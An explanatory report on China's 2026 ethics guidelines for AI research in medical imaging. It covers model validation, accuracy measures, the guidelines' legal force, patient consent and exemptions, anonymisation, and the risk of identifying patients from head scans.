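# China's 2026 ethics guidelines for AI in medical imaging

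## What did China publish in August 2026, and what does it cover?

The Ethical Guidelines for Research on Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (*人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引*) are a ten-page Chinese government document on how researchers should build, test and introduce computer programs that read medical scans. The medical ethics subcommittee of China's National Science and Technology Ethics Commission (the Commission) wrote them, and the Ministry of Science and Technology posted the Chinese text on its website on 27 August 2026. The newspaper Science and Technology Daily covered the posting that afternoon in Liu Yin's *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步* (2026). The state news agency Xinhua published a short English report, *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026), on 28 August. Most readers outside China will know the guidelines from that report or from copies of it.

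The guidelines are not a law. In its notice *《脑机接口研究伦理指引》和《人—非人动物嵌合体研究伦理指引》发布* (2024), the ministry offered two earlier sets from the Commission to institutions and researchers "for reference". The new set comes as Chinese hospitals are building their own language models and working AI into daily care, according to China Daily's October report *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026).

### How an imaging model works

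China's National Health Commission listed medical imaging first in its 2024 catalogue of AI applications, *卫生健康行业人工智能应用场景参考指引*. The commission had in mind software that finds very small lesions and shows doctors where they are, to help catch diseases such as lung cancer early.

A typical case is a model that detects lung nodules on chest CT scans, which are stacks of cross-sectional pictures. A nodule shows up as a small round spot. Most are harmless, but a nodule is often the earliest visible sign of lung cancer, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Lung Cancer* (2025). The model typically draws a box around each suspicious spot and scores how much it looks like a nodule. Spots that score above a chosen cut-off appear on the radiologist's screen.

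Radiologists mark the nodules on a large collection of scans, and the program learns from these marks rather than from written rules about what a nodule looks like. In each round of training, the program makes a prediction for one of the scans. A training procedure compares the prediction with the radiologists' marks and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many thousands of rounds, the program's predictions mostly match the radiologists' marks on those scans.

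That agreement proves little by itself, because a program with millions of adjustable numbers can fit the quirks of particular patients or of one hospital's scanner. Developers divide their scans into separate sets for three steps, which *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”* (2020) lists as training, tuning and testing. For tuning, they run several versions of the model on scans not used in training and choose settings such as the cut-off score. They keep the version that does best on the tuning scans, so its score on them is inflated too. Only the test set, which they hold back until the model is finished, gives a fair estimate of its performance.

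The difference between results on training scans and on independent scans can be large. *Deep learning-based detection and classification of airway nodules on CT* (2026) reports that its model, which does a task closely related to lung-nodule detection, found 86.2% of airway nodules on its training scans and 73.7% on independent test scans. For nodules between 4 and 6 millimetres, the figure fell from 90.6% to 67.8%.

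It also matters where the test scans come from. *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)*, a reporting checklist for imaging studies, defines a test as internal if its data come from the same institutions as the training or tuning scans, and external if they come from different ones. *Anatomical-Contextual YOLOv8–YOLOv12 Framework for Pulmonary Nodule Detection in CT* (2026) trained a lung-nodule model on 5,000 CT slices from 320 patients in one public collection and used a second collection only for external evaluation.

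The guidelines use the word "validation" (验证) in two senses. In clause 2.2, "validation data" means the data used to tune a model. In clause 5.2, "internal validation" and "external validation" mean testing. The 2020 paper on the term found the same inconsistency across the research literature. A reader who applied the first meaning to clause 5.2 would conclude that developers should tune their model on another hospital's scans, which would spoil the test that the drafters want.

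Clauses 2.8 to 2.10 define three measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model clears. Precision is the share of the model's positive results that are correct. Suppose 1,000 people have a chest CT and 100 of them have a nodule. A model that flags 90 of those 100 and clears 855 of the other 900 has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 135 people in total, 90 of them correctly, so its precision is 67%. If only 20 of the 1,000 people had a nodule, the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag 18 of them and 49 people without one, and its precision would fall to 27%.

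The guidelines define the three measures over "samples" (样本), not people, without specifying what a sample is. This is a gap for nodules, because one scan can hold several and there is no natural way to count the places where a nodule is absent. The airway team counted 40 false alarms across 136 scans from the negative group, or 0.29 per scan.

### The six parts

In Part 1, the subcommittee says the guidelines are meant to guide basic algorithm research, technical development, clinical validation and the move into practice, and to prevent ethical risks along the way.

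Part 2 defines ten terms, including the three accuracy measures, masking (hiding identifying details in data), the algorithmic "black box", explainability, and hallucination, which here means output that looks credible but does not match the facts or the input. The longest entry sorts imaging data into five groups: raw images, training data, pre-training data, synthetic data (images that an algorithm generates), and validation and test data. Pre-training means training a model on other images before it learns from the scans relevant to its task, and the drafters divide this data into medical and non-medical. Their example of medical pre-training data seems to be a mistake, because it describes a model that learned from ordinary photographs before fine-tuning on medical images, which belongs in the non-medical category.

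Part 3 sets out six principles, and part 4 adds four general requirements. Researchers must obey the law, and they should obtain written consent from participants, define who is responsible for what, and disclose conflicts of interest.

Part 5 is the longest and most specific, with three divisions on data, algorithms and ethics review. Under it, a team with a nodule model needs common standards for who may label the scans and how they outline a nodule, and should check the model's results across different scanners, hospitals and populations. The ethics committee, which approves and monitors such research at a hospital, university or company, should keep watching for performance drift, a change in the model's accuracy after it enters use.

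Under Part 6, on public communication, researchers should take ethics training, describe their results accurately, and help patients and the public understand what the research is for. In a closing note, the subcommittee commits to reviewing the document regularly and revising it when needed.

The guidelines use the word 应, "should" (in Chinese statutes, usually "shall"), for nearly all of this. They use 必须, "must", only twice: a doctor must decide the final diagnosis and treatment, and humans must remain ultimately responsible. Flat prohibitions are also rare. Researchers may not use imaging research as a cover for illegal or harmful activity, pass off synthetic data as real patients' data, or use synthetic data to inflate a model's performance or to get around ethics review.

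Zhang Jun, head of radiology at Huadong Hospital in Shanghai, told Liu that the document moves China from advocating principles to detailed guidance. This is partly true of part 5, which lists the tests a developer should run but sets no pass mark for any of them; sensitivity, specificity and precision need only reach an "appropriate standard". Wang Guoyu, a member of the subcommittee, told Liu that hospitals, developers and ethics committees still have to turn the norms into working procedures.

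### The six principles

Most of the principles are too broad to be controversial, but each includes at least one demand that a research team could act on. The right-hand column below applies that demand to the nodule model.

| Principle | A concrete demand | In the nodule case |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human welfare | Put patients' health interests first, and weigh the effects on health and safety | Ask whether finding more tiny nodules helps patients or mostly sends them for needless follow-up scans |
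| Fairness | Attend to the differing needs of children, older people and people with rare diseases | Check whether the model misses more nodules in older patients |
| Respect for human agency | Leave the final diagnosis and treatment plan to a doctor | The radiologist decides what a marked spot is |
| Privacy and data security | Set up a system for authorising the use of data and for withdrawing that authorisation | Keep track of which scans belong to a patient who withdraws |
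| Safety and control | Manage risks before, during and after use | Agree in advance what happens if a new scanner upsets the model |
| Transparency and trustworthiness | Make the model traceable from development through training to deployment | Record which scans each version learned from |

Qu Jingjing of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory told Liu that the subcommittee raised the last two to principles because of the particular characteristics of imaging AI. Under the third principle, patients have a right to know AI's role in their diagnosis and treatment, as well as its risks and limits, and to decide for themselves whether to accept it.

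### Research, products and ordinary care

Although the guidelines are about research, some of their provisions go beyond it, including a patient's right to refuse AI in a routine diagnosis. Clause 4.1 applies the duty to follow law and ethical norms from data collection and algorithm development through to product registration and clinical deployment. Clause 5.3 has the ethics committee monitor a model after it goes live. The guidelines define ten terms, but "research" is not one of them, so they don't specify where research ends.

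The guidelines seem to cover every stage of a model that starts as a research project. They would apply to a hospital team that trains and tests a nodule model, helps a company register it, and then monitors it in use. It is less clear how far they cover a hospital that only buys a finished nodule detector. The provisions on the doctor's decision and the patient's choice make little sense unless they apply there too, but the guidelines contain no requirements for choosing or buying a product, or for training the staff who will use it. They also contain no procedure for registering a product, no penalties, and no rule for dividing liability after a missed cancer.

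The guidelines also define "imaging" loosely. Clause 2.1 lists digital X-ray, CT, MRI, ultrasound and two kinds of nuclear scan, SPECT and PET, but only as examples. The National Health Commission's 2024 catalogue counts much more as imaging, including pathology slides, photographs of the skin and retina, endoscopy and electrocardiograms. A team working on retinal photographs could argue that the guidelines do or don't apply to it, though it would lose little by following them. The guidelines do cover models that combine scans with medical records and genetic data, since clause 5.2 encourages such work, but not a hospital chatbot that never handles images.

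### Where press reports depart from the text

News reports differ from the guidelines on withdrawing consent, and the difference matters in practice. Xinhua told English readers that participants may withdraw their authorisation "at any time". The agency's longer Chinese report, which ran as Beijing Daily's *我国人工智能医学影像研究迎来首部专项伦理指引* (2026), has the same phrase (随时). Clause 4.2 omits it, providing only that researchers should allow participants to withdraw consent. The clause does not specify what happens if someone withdraws after the model has been trained on their scan. *China issues ethical guidelines for AI use in medical imaging*, from the Bangladeshi news agency UNB, repeated "at any time", called the guidelines "rules", and dated the announcement to Friday 28 August, a day after the ministry's posting.

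Xinhua's English report also omits the exemption from consent, which may affect more scans than any other sentence in the guidelines. An ethics committee can waive consent for existing scans if the people who provided them have already signed a consent form, the scans are anonymised, and the committee confirms that the project meets the 2023 Measures, China's binding rules for ethical review of research involving humans. The Chinese report mentions the exemption but leaves out the requirement for an earlier signed consent form, which makes the exemption sound much broader than it is.

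The other differences between the reports and the guideline are smaller. Xinhua reported a general ban on exaggerating a model's performance, but the guideline's outright ban covers only exaggeration using synthetic data. Part 6 separately asks researchers to avoid one-sided or false claims. The phrase "imbalanced training samples" in the English report is Xinhua's. The guideline refers more broadly to bias that can enter when researchers collect data, label it, train a model or evaluate it. The Chinese headline calls the document the country's first dedicated ethics guideline for imaging AI, which may be true, but the subcommittee does not claim this in the text.

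In an article in Science and Technology Daily, Liu writes that the document clarifies the responsibilities of researchers, medical institutions, companies and regulators. Clause 4.3 also names clinical doctors, whom Liu includes in a shorter report published the same day, *科技部最新发布，规范AI医学影像研究* (2026). Neither report mentions that the clause assigns no specific duties to any of the five parties. It calls for a system in which each party's duties are clear, and leaves whoever sets up that system to define them.

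## Who wrote the guidelines, and does anyone have to follow them?

An expert subcommittee wrote the guidelines, and no law obliges anyone to follow them. But they overlap with binding rules on research and privacy, so a team that ignored them completely would probably break the law. Ethics committees can also make other parts of the guidelines a condition for approving a study.

### The Commission

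China set up the Commission after news broke in late 2018 that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had created the world's first gene-edited babies, an experiment that scientists almost everywhere condemned. A high-level reform committee approved the plan for a national ethics body on 24 July 2019, according to China Daily's *国家科技伦理委员会(guójiā kējì lúnlǐ wěiyuánhuì)* (2019). The Commission later set up three subcommittees, for life sciences, medicine and AI, as Caixin Global's *How China Is Sharpening Ethics Rules for Scientific Research* (2023) reports.

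The Commission was originally a decision-making and coordinating body of the State Council, China's cabinet. It lost that role in March 2023, when China reorganised its Party and government institutions. The *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the Commission an "academic and professional expert committee". It now answers to a new Communist Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission.

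The cover notices of two sets of binding rules show the change. In February 2023 the Commission passed the 2023 Measures, and the State Council then agreed to their release. In September ten government and Party-linked bodies issued general measures for ethics review in science and technology, which the new Party body had approved. Under Article 40 of those general measures, the Commission keeps an advisory role, and the ministry should seek its professional and academic opinion on important questions of oversight.

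A 2022 policy from the central Party and State Council offices, available in English as CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), put the ministry in charge of the day-to-day work of the Commission's secretariat. Since the reorganisation, the ministry has also housed the executive office of the Party body above the Commission. These ties probably explain why a text by an expert subcommittee appears on the ministry's website without being a ministry order. The 2022 policy also called for ethics guidelines in life science, medicine and AI, so the imaging guidelines are part of a planned series.

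### The earlier guidelines

At least four sets of guidelines came before this one. The AI subcommittee wrote a set on brain–computer interfaces, which let a person control a machine through brain signals, and the life sciences subcommittee wrote one on chimeras, animals that carry human cells. The ministry released both in its February 2024 notice. Guidelines on human genome editing followed in July 2024, and the life sciences subcommittee completed a set on human gene data in May 2026.

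The guidelines on brain–computer interfaces, gene data and imaging have almost the same structure, from definitions and principles to a final part on public communication. All three end with the same promise of regular evaluation and revision, but none gives a date or criteria for the first evaluation.

Three of the earlier topics were already subject to a compulsory check. The general measures of September 2023 came with a list of research that needs a second review by outside experts. The list includes basic research that alters the genes of human embryos, growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells, and clinical studies of brain implants for neurological and psychiatric diseases. It does not name medical imaging. One entry covers highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk, but research on a nodule model that leaves the diagnosis to a radiologist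 would probably fall outside it and not need the second review.

It is hard to tell whether the earlier guidelines changed what researchers do, because there seems to be no published evaluation of any of them. If practice did change in brain–computer interface research, the cause might be the compulsory expert review, which took effect on 1 December 2023, two months before the ministry released the guidelines for that field.

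### What "must" means here

The imaging guidelines use "must" (必须) only for the doctor's final decision and for human responsibility. The word shows which points the subcommittee considers non-negotiable, but it adds no legal force. If a hospital let the nodule model issue diagnoses with no doctor involved, that would contradict clause 3.3, but the guidelines set no penalty and give no authority the power to investigate. Clause 4.1 uses a related word (须) for obeying Chinese law, which researchers have to do anyway.

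Readers can't reliably judge the other guidelines' legal force from their wording either. The gene data guidelines use 应当, the standard word for "shall" in Chinese statutes, almost throughout, but they also contain no penalties.

English news reports make it harder to tell which documents are binding. In August, Xinhua wrote that the imaging guidelines "require" consent and "prohibit" exaggeration. In April, Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) had called the binding 2026 AI ethics measures a "trial guideline". The South China Morning Post also called the 2023 Measures a "guideline" in its headline, *China’s new bioethics guideline ‘most comprehensive’ since He Jiankui gene-edited baby scandal*.

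The cover notice is a better guide to whether recipients must follow a document. The ministry offered the brain–computer interface and chimera guidelines "for reference", whereas the departments that issued the 2023 Measures and the general measures instructed recipients to implement them.

### The binding rules

Four sets of binding rules matter most for imaging research. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is the only one of the four that sets its own fines.

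| Rules | Who has to follow them | Who enforces them | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 Measures | Hospitals, universities and research institutes, with their ethics committees and researchers | Health authorities for hospitals; the education ministry or another supervising department for the rest | Administrative penalties and discipline, with no amounts given; a record in a research-integrity database |
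| The general measures (September 2023) | The same institutions, plus companies | Local governments and sector ministries, with the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinating | Penalties under other laws and rules |
| The 2026 AI ethics measures | Institutions and companies whose AI work may put health, dignity or public order at risk | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology with other departments, and local authorities | Penalties under data, privacy, cybersecurity and science laws |
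| Personal Information Protection Law | Any organisation that handles personal information | The Cyberspace Administration of China, sector ministries and local departments | Fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover; compensation |

**The 2023 Measures** have the most detailed sanctions for research misconduct in a hospital. Under Articles 44 to 46, local health authorities can punish a hospital that carries out research without any ethics review, a committee that fails to follow up the studies it approved, and a researcher who starts without approval or breaks the rules on consent. Under Article 42, if a committee refuses to correct its faults and the breach is serious, the institution must reorganise the committee, remove its chair and hold the people responsible to account.

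Anyone may report a breach under Article 43. Under Article 47, a breach of another law is handled under that law. The authorities must publish the action they take, and under Article 48 they enter serious offenders in a national database, which can lead to penalties from several departments at once. Article 49 provides for civil liability for harm and prosecution for crimes.

The Measures also contain the right to withdraw from a study at any time, which Xinhua attributed to the guidelines.

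These sanctions may be weaker in practice than on paper. The Measures set no fine amounts and leave the penalty to other laws. For universities and research institutes, they specify only that the supervising department will deal with the matter. Article 2's list of institutions does not include companies, although they develop many imaging models. The Measures affect companies indirectly through Article 28, which requires a hospital that supplies scans to a company to review the study, set out in an agreement how the company may use the data, and supervise what happens to the data afterwards.

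The general measures close part of that gap because they name companies directly. They cover research involving people, personal data or animals, and other work that could pose ethical risks to health, the environment or public order. A company that works in medicine or AI needs its own ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. Institutions without a committee must delegate the review to an outside committee, as the International Bar Association's *How China regulates ethical issues in ‘AI+life science’* explains.

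Article 47 lists the main offences, including forging an approval, starting without one and going beyond what the committee approved. Institutions usually investigate their own breaches first, because Article 49 gives them primary responsibility for doing so. A hospital or company with a valuable model has a reason to avoid a thorough investigation. If the institution or its head is under suspicion, the case goes to a higher department or, where there is none, to the provincial science authority.

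**The 2026 AI ethics measures** took effect on publication in April. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation. Under Article 15, an ethics committee should focus on the choice of training data, protection against bias, the model's reliability in unusual conditions, explainability, record-keeping and privacy. Part 5 of the imaging guidelines covers most of these subjects in more detail, which means much of it expands on what a committee already has to consider.

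The guidelines' reference list nevertheless omits these measures, which ten departments had published four months earlier. It does include the privacy law, the 2023 Measures and the general measures. The drafters may have compiled the list before April. The omission has no legal effect, because clause 4.1 refers to Chinese law in general, but a researcher using the list as a checklist would miss the newest rules on AI. The list also omits the Data Security Law and the medical device regulations, both of which appear in the brain–computer interface guidelines.

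**The Personal Information Protection Law** treats health information as sensitive and applies to an identifiable chest scan whether or not the hospital is doing research. The maximum fines in the table are for serious breaches. Regulators can also fine the individuals responsible up to 1 million yuan and bar them from senior posts for a period. A patient who is harmed can sue, and the organisation must then prove it was not at fault.

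A team that passed identifiable scans to a company without a legal basis could face a large fine. But none of the four sets of rules has a specific penalty for testing a nodule model only on scans from the team's own hospital, which would ignore one of the most useful requests in the guidelines.

### How the guidelines could become binding in practice

The guidelines' recommendations are most likely to become binding through an ethics committee, which can approve a study, reject it or ask for changes first. For example, a committee might approve the nodule study only if the team also tests the model at a second hospital, as clause 5.2 recommends. The test would then be part of the approved plan. If the team skipped it, the committee could suspend or end the study at a follow-up review, and continuing without approval is an offence under the 2023 Measures.

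Each ethics committee decides whether to apply the guidelines. Article 45 allows penalties for a committee that does not follow the principles of ethics review and the relevant rules, but a document issued as guidance is probably not one of those rules. Two hospitals could therefore apply the guidelines very differently without either committee breaking the law.

The general measures may also give the guidelines more direct legal force. Article 3 requires researchers to comply with "science and technology ethics norms" (科技伦理规范) as well as the law, and Article 46 lets anyone report a breach of those norms. The measures do not define the term. If it includes the Commission's guidelines, someone could file a complaint against a team for ignoring them. The case for this reading is weak, though. The 2022 policy mentions "norms and guidelines" side by side, which suggests that they are different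 things, and Article 47 does not list a breach of norms as a separate offence. Its final item does cover any other violation of the measures, so an authority could perhaps use that.

At least one local government has given force to an earlier voluntary text on AI. In September 2021 a national expert committee published AI ethics norms, which it described as ethical guidance for people and organisations that manage, develop, supply or use AI. In December 2024 Chongqing's science and technology bureau issued its own instructions on ethics review and told districts and institutions to follow them. The bureau cited both national law and the 2021 norms as bases for the instructions. It also added activities involving the management, development, supply or use of AI to the research that needs review. That category is not in the national measures of 2023, and its wording closely matches the 2021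 norms.

The Chongqing case shows that a local authority can turn guidance into a duty without a new national law. But this took more than three years, and the 2021 norms came from a different body than the imaging guidelines and covered all of AI. A city would have less reason to rewrite its review rules for medical imaging alone.

Funders can also press researchers to follow ethics rules. Under the general measures, the department that manages a publicly funded project investigates ethics breaches in it. Possible punishments under the 2022 policy include recovering the money and a temporary ban on government-funded research. Hunan province has separate ethics rules for projects in its science programme. A funder could make the imaging guidelines binding on a research team by writing them into the grant contract the team signs.

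Article 29 of the 2023 Measures requires journals to confirm that an ethics committee approved a study before they publish it, and researchers must supply the proof. An editor who follows this rule will reject a study that had no ethics review, but does not have to check whether the researchers followed the guidelines. The Measures set no specific penalty for a journal that fails to confirm approval.

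The guidelines would not bind a judge, but a court could treat them as evidence of what a careful hospital or developer should have done, for example in a lawsuit over leaked scans. The guidelines came out only three months ago, so it is too early to expect such a judgment.

### Expert reaction and follow-up

Liu quoted three experts in Science and Technology Daily, the ministry's newspaper, and all three welcomed the guidelines. Liu identified one of them, Professor Wang Guoyu, as a member of the subcommittee, but did not mention any such tie for Zhang Jun, whose hospital is affiliated with Fudan University, or Qu Jingjing of the Shanghai AI laboratory.

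Wang's comments are the most useful because they partly fill the gap clause 4.3 leaves about each party's duties. Wang thinks hospitals should manage ethics throughout clinical research and use, and improve their systems for review, data security and risk control. Developers should be mainly responsible for lawful data, validation and continued monitoring. Wang also wants ethics committees to get better at handling risks that change over time. This division is sensible, but it comes from a newspaper interview and has no official standing.

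Qu said the guidelines show China's firm position on the ethics of medical AI. None of the three discussed what should happen to a team that ignores the guidelines.

Independent or critical comment on the guidelines is hard to find. The closest is older criticism of Chinese bioethics rules in general. The Hastings Center's *From Gene-Edited Embryos to Covid* pointed to legal gaps in some of the rules on genetic engineering and assisted reproduction, and to a tension between encouraging new research and limiting it with stricter ethics rules. Clause 4.3 of the 2026 guidelines has a similar tension. It calls for a system of responsibility that promotes innovation and ensures safety, but does not specify which takes priority when they conflict.

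Between September and early December 2026, the Commission and the ministry also do not seem to have published a model review form, a training programme or a date for the first evaluation. Any of these would help the many ethics committees that have to decide for themselves what counts as an "appropriate standard" of accuracy.

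## When may researchers use a patient's scans?

Researchers normally need the patient's written consent. There is an exemption for old, anonymised scans, but it is hard to apply because the binding rules behind it contain no matching provision, and removing the name from a scan does not always hide the patient's identity.

### Consent

Clause 4.2 requires written consent, and the ethics committee must approve both the form and how researchers obtain consent. The 2023 Measures set more detailed rules. Under Article 36, the form must cover the study's purpose and risks, how the team will use the data, and whether it will share or reuse them. Researchers must go through the form item by item and give people time to decide. For a child, a guardian signs, and the researchers also seek the child's agreement in terms the child can understand.

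The item on sharing and reuse matters for old scans. The 2016 ethics review rules that China's then health ministry issued for hospitals required consent forms to describe confidentiality, but not sharing or reuse. Many people who joined a study before 2023 may therefore have signed a form that mentioned neither.

Imaging researchers often reuse scans. They could use a chest CT to train a nodule model this year and a heart disease model next year. Clause 4.2 calls for "dynamic consent" where necessary, but the guidelines neither define the term nor explain when it is necessary. In dynamic consent, researchers stay in touch with participants, often through an app or website, and ask them about each new use. A patient could refuse the heart study and stay in the nodule study. This only works if the team can still link each scan to a person, so it does not suit anonymised data.

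*New requirements and key points for review for research related to health information data* (Chen Lu, He Yan, Xu Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes three less burdensome ways to handle consent. With broad consent, a patient agrees once to a range of future research and relies on the institution to control it. With tiered consent, the patient chooses from a list of uses. With an opt-out system, the hospital may use routine data unless the patient objects. The paper describes this last option as new to China, where people are expected to opt in under current rules.

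Broad consent can lead to research that donors object to. Chen and colleagues cite the case of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe whose members gave blood to Arizona State University researchers in 1990 for work on diabetes. The researchers later used leftover blood to study the tribe's geographical origins and mental illness among its members. The tribe said its members had agreed only to diabetes research, and the findings on its origins contradicted its beliefs.

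### The exemption for old scans

The exemption in clause 4.2 requires an earlier signed consent form, anonymised scans, and the committee's confirmation that the project meets the 2023 Measures. Since the patient has already signed a form, the exemption is most sensibly read as waiving fresh consent for the new study. But the clause does not specify what the earlier form must have covered. If a consent form for the CT examination itself were enough, the condition would protect hardly anyone, because such a form has nothing to do with research. The drafters probably had in mind something like Article 39 of the 2016 rules, which they list as a reference. That article covers people who donated biological samples and agreed to the use of the samples and related information in all medical research. On this reading, the earlier consent must be broad enough to include the new project.

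The reference to the 2023 Measures causes a bigger problem, because they contain no consent waiver for old data. Article 33 requires a signed consent form before research begins. Article 32 waives only the ethics review. It applies to four kinds of study, including those that use anonymised data or lawfully obtained public data, and only if the study harms nobody and involves no sensitive personal information or commercial interests. The drafters may have been thinking of Article 32, since it is the only article in the Measures that mentions anonymised data. But Article 32 lets a project skip the committee review that clause 4.2 requires.

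Consent waivers nevertheless continue in practice. The Measures do not repeal the 2016 rules, and a handbook for ethics committees published four months after the Measures still includes the older waivers. The handbook, *涉及人的临床研究伦理审查委员会建设指南（2023版）* (2023), comes from the Chinese Hospital Association and the office of the National Health Commission's medical ethics expert committee. Shenzhen's 2024 standard on ethics review also lets committees waive consent in special circumstances.

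| Rule | What it waives | Main conditions | Commercial projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guidelines, clause 4.2 | Consent | Earlier signed form; anonymised past scans; committee confirms that the 2023 Measures are met | Not mentioned |
| The 2023 Measures, Article 32 | Ethics review | For data studies: anonymised or lawful public data, no harm, no sensitive personal information | Excluded |
| The 2016 rules, Article 39 | Signing a consent form | Either identifiable data from people the team can no longer find, with no privacy at stake, or sample donors who agreed to all medical research | Excluded in the first case |
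| The 2023 handbook | Consent | Minimal risk and no damage to participants' rights, plus both cases from the 2016 rules | Excluded |

The handbook's version mistakenly presents its conditions as necessary and sufficient, so a project would have to meet all of them. But one condition concerns people whom nobody can find and another concerns sample donors, and a study that uses only scans has no sample donors. A committee has to treat these two conditions as alternatives, as the 2016 rules do, or no study that uses only scans could qualify. The handbook and the guidelines both clearly require ethics review for a project with a consent waiver.

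### Two projects with the same scans

Suppose a hospital holds chest CTs of 10,000 patients from 2019 to 2022. A university team wants to train a nodule model on the scans and publish the results, and a company wants to use them to build a product.

The university's case is straightforward if the patients once signed a general agreement to research. If the hospital anonymises the scans and the committee confirms that the project meets the Measures, clause 4.2 allows the committee to waive consent.

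If the patients only came for treatment and signed nothing about research, clause 4.2 probably does not help the team. Article 32 might still excuse the study from review, since the scans are anonymised and nobody plans to sell anything. The team would still have a duty under Article 33 to obtain consent from patients it can no longer trace. It would be sensible to ask the committee for a decision anyway, because the team will need proof of approval to publish. In Shenzhen, the team could not excuse itself from review, because the city's standard requires an application, which the committee's chair must confirm.

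Article 32's condition on sensitive information is also hard to interpret. Health information is sensitive, but Article 4 of the Personal Information Protection Law does not count anonymised information as personal information. Read literally, the condition therefore does not apply to a properly anonymised scan. A stricter committee could apply it to the original scan, in which case every medical imaging study would need review.

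The team may also want to know which nodules later turned out to be cancer. This requires scans that the hospital can still link to patients, so neither clause 4.2 nor the anonymised-data route in Article 32 applies. The older waiver for patients who cannot be found is also hard to claim when the hospital has their telephone numbers, so the team will probably need to ask for consent.

**The company** cannot use Article 32 or that older waiver, because both exclude commercial interests. Clause 4.2 does not, so the company could use the exemption if the patients' earlier consent covered it. A patient who agreed to "medical research" may not have expected a company to profit from the scan. A careful committee would check whether the old consent form mentioned companies or product development, but the guidelines do not require this.

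Individual hospitals can be stricter. Peking Union Medical College Hospital's consent waiver form, which cites the handbook's 2020 edition, requires applicants to declare that the results involve no commercial interests and will not serve as a diagnostic aid. Even the university team would struggle to make this declaration, because a nodule detector is a diagnostic aid.

University projects can also become products. If the team later licensed its model to a company, it would have to submit the changed plan to the committee under Article 23 of the Measures. Article 38 requires new consent when a substantive change to the research concerns the participants, but the team can't get that consent once the data are anonymised and nobody can trace them. The committee should therefore ask about commercial plans before the hospital anonymises any data.

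### Masking and anonymisation

Clause 2.3 defines masking loosely, as processing the original data to shield the sensitive parts. Covering a name in the corner of an X-ray would qualify. Clause 5.1 sets a stricter standard when a hospital shares scans with a technical team or a third party for research. The hospital must mask health and biometric information so that the result cannot identify anyone, directly or indirectly, and nobody can restore the original.

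This is almost exactly how Article 73 of the Personal Information Protection Law defines anonymisation. The law also has a weaker category, de-identified information, which cannot identify a person without additional information (*Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021). If a hospital replaces a patient's name with "0417" and keeps a list of names and codes, the scan is de-identified, because someone with the list could identify the patient. The law still applies to it. To anonymise the scan, the hospital would have to destroy the list, remove dates and other identifying details, and make sure that the image itself could not identify the patient.

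Clause 5.1 uses the word for masking but requires anonymisation. A team that read only the definition could share coded scans and believe it had complied. The strict standard would also rule out a common and useful arrangement, in which the hospital keeps the list linking codes to patients and later tells the researchers which nodules became cancer. The clause has no exception for patients who agree to this. The drafters may not have intended a rule this strict.

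Chinese legal scholars doubt that anyone can meet Article 73's standard. Xu Ke (2024), in *复活僵尸法条*, calls the exclusion of anonymised information from the law a "zombie" provision, which exists on paper but goes unused because it assumes zero risk. *个人信息匿名化的理论基础与制度建构* traces the problem to Article 73's two conditions, that the data cannot identify anyone and that nobody can restore them. It proposes treating data as impossible to restore if a prior risk assessment shows that restoring them would be far more difficult and time-consuming than an ordinary party would accept.

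Gao Fuping (2022) argues in *个人信息流通利用的制度基础* for relying less on anonymisation, because processing a dataset cannot remove the risk that somebody later analyses it to single people out. Gao proposes "controlled de-identification", in which the holder removes direct identifiers and then controls what recipients can do to identify people. This suits medical research better, since a hospital can enforce a contract and log access more easily than it can prove that re-identification is impossible. But it would need a change in the law, or at least a generous interpretation.

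A draft national standard on anonymisation may settle part of the argument. According to Mok's *Guidelines and Evaluation Methods for Anonymization of Personal Information* (2025), the draft requires anonymisation to be irreversible and to leave an extremely low risk of re-identification. A hospital could try to measure that risk, which it could not do with an absolute guarantee. The consultation ran from 27 August to 26 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Committee opened consultation on national standard* (2025), and the committee does not seem to have published a final version.

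European regulators are moving towards a test for anonymity that depends on who holds the data. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and not for another. Coded scans could then count as anonymous for a company that has no realistic way to identify the patients, even though the hospital can identify them. Clause 5.1 of China's guidelines does not make this distinction.

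### Can someone identify a patient from the picture?

A patient can sometimes be identified from a head scan, because a CT or MRI records the surface of the face and ordinary software can rebuild it in three dimensions.

*Development of a defacing algorithm to protect the privacy* (2025) describes a way to remove faces from CT scans of people with head and neck cancer. The researchers tested the privacy protection on 70 randomly chosen patients, each of whom had a second scan, typically taken a week or more after the first. For each patient, they made frontal pictures of three digital heads: one from the first scan, one from the second, and one from the first scan after removing the face. They then used face-recognition software to try to match the pictures. The second scan makes the test realistic, because two pictures from almost the same moment are easier to match and could give misleading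 results. A hospital could run a similar check before it releases head scans, but the test compares one scan with another, and an intruder is more likely to have a photograph.

*Reproducibility of Facial Information in Three-Dimensional Reconstructed Head Images* (2023) reports that Schwarz and colleagues' software matched people's photographs to faces rebuilt from MRI scans 83% of the time. The scans had thin slices, 1.2 millimetres apart. Slice thickness affects how accurately software can rebuild a face, so older scans with thick slices probably carry less risk.

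The software achieved its 83% success rate by looking for the match to a given photograph in a limited set of rebuilt faces. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, a report on a US meeting about removing identities from medical images, explains that this is much easier than searching the whole world for the owner of one unknown scan. The 83% therefore does not mean that a stranger could name most people in a hospital archive, but it is high enough to suggest caution about sharing scans with the face intact. The easier attack is also quite plausible, because an employer or relative may know that someone joined a study and want to see that person's results.

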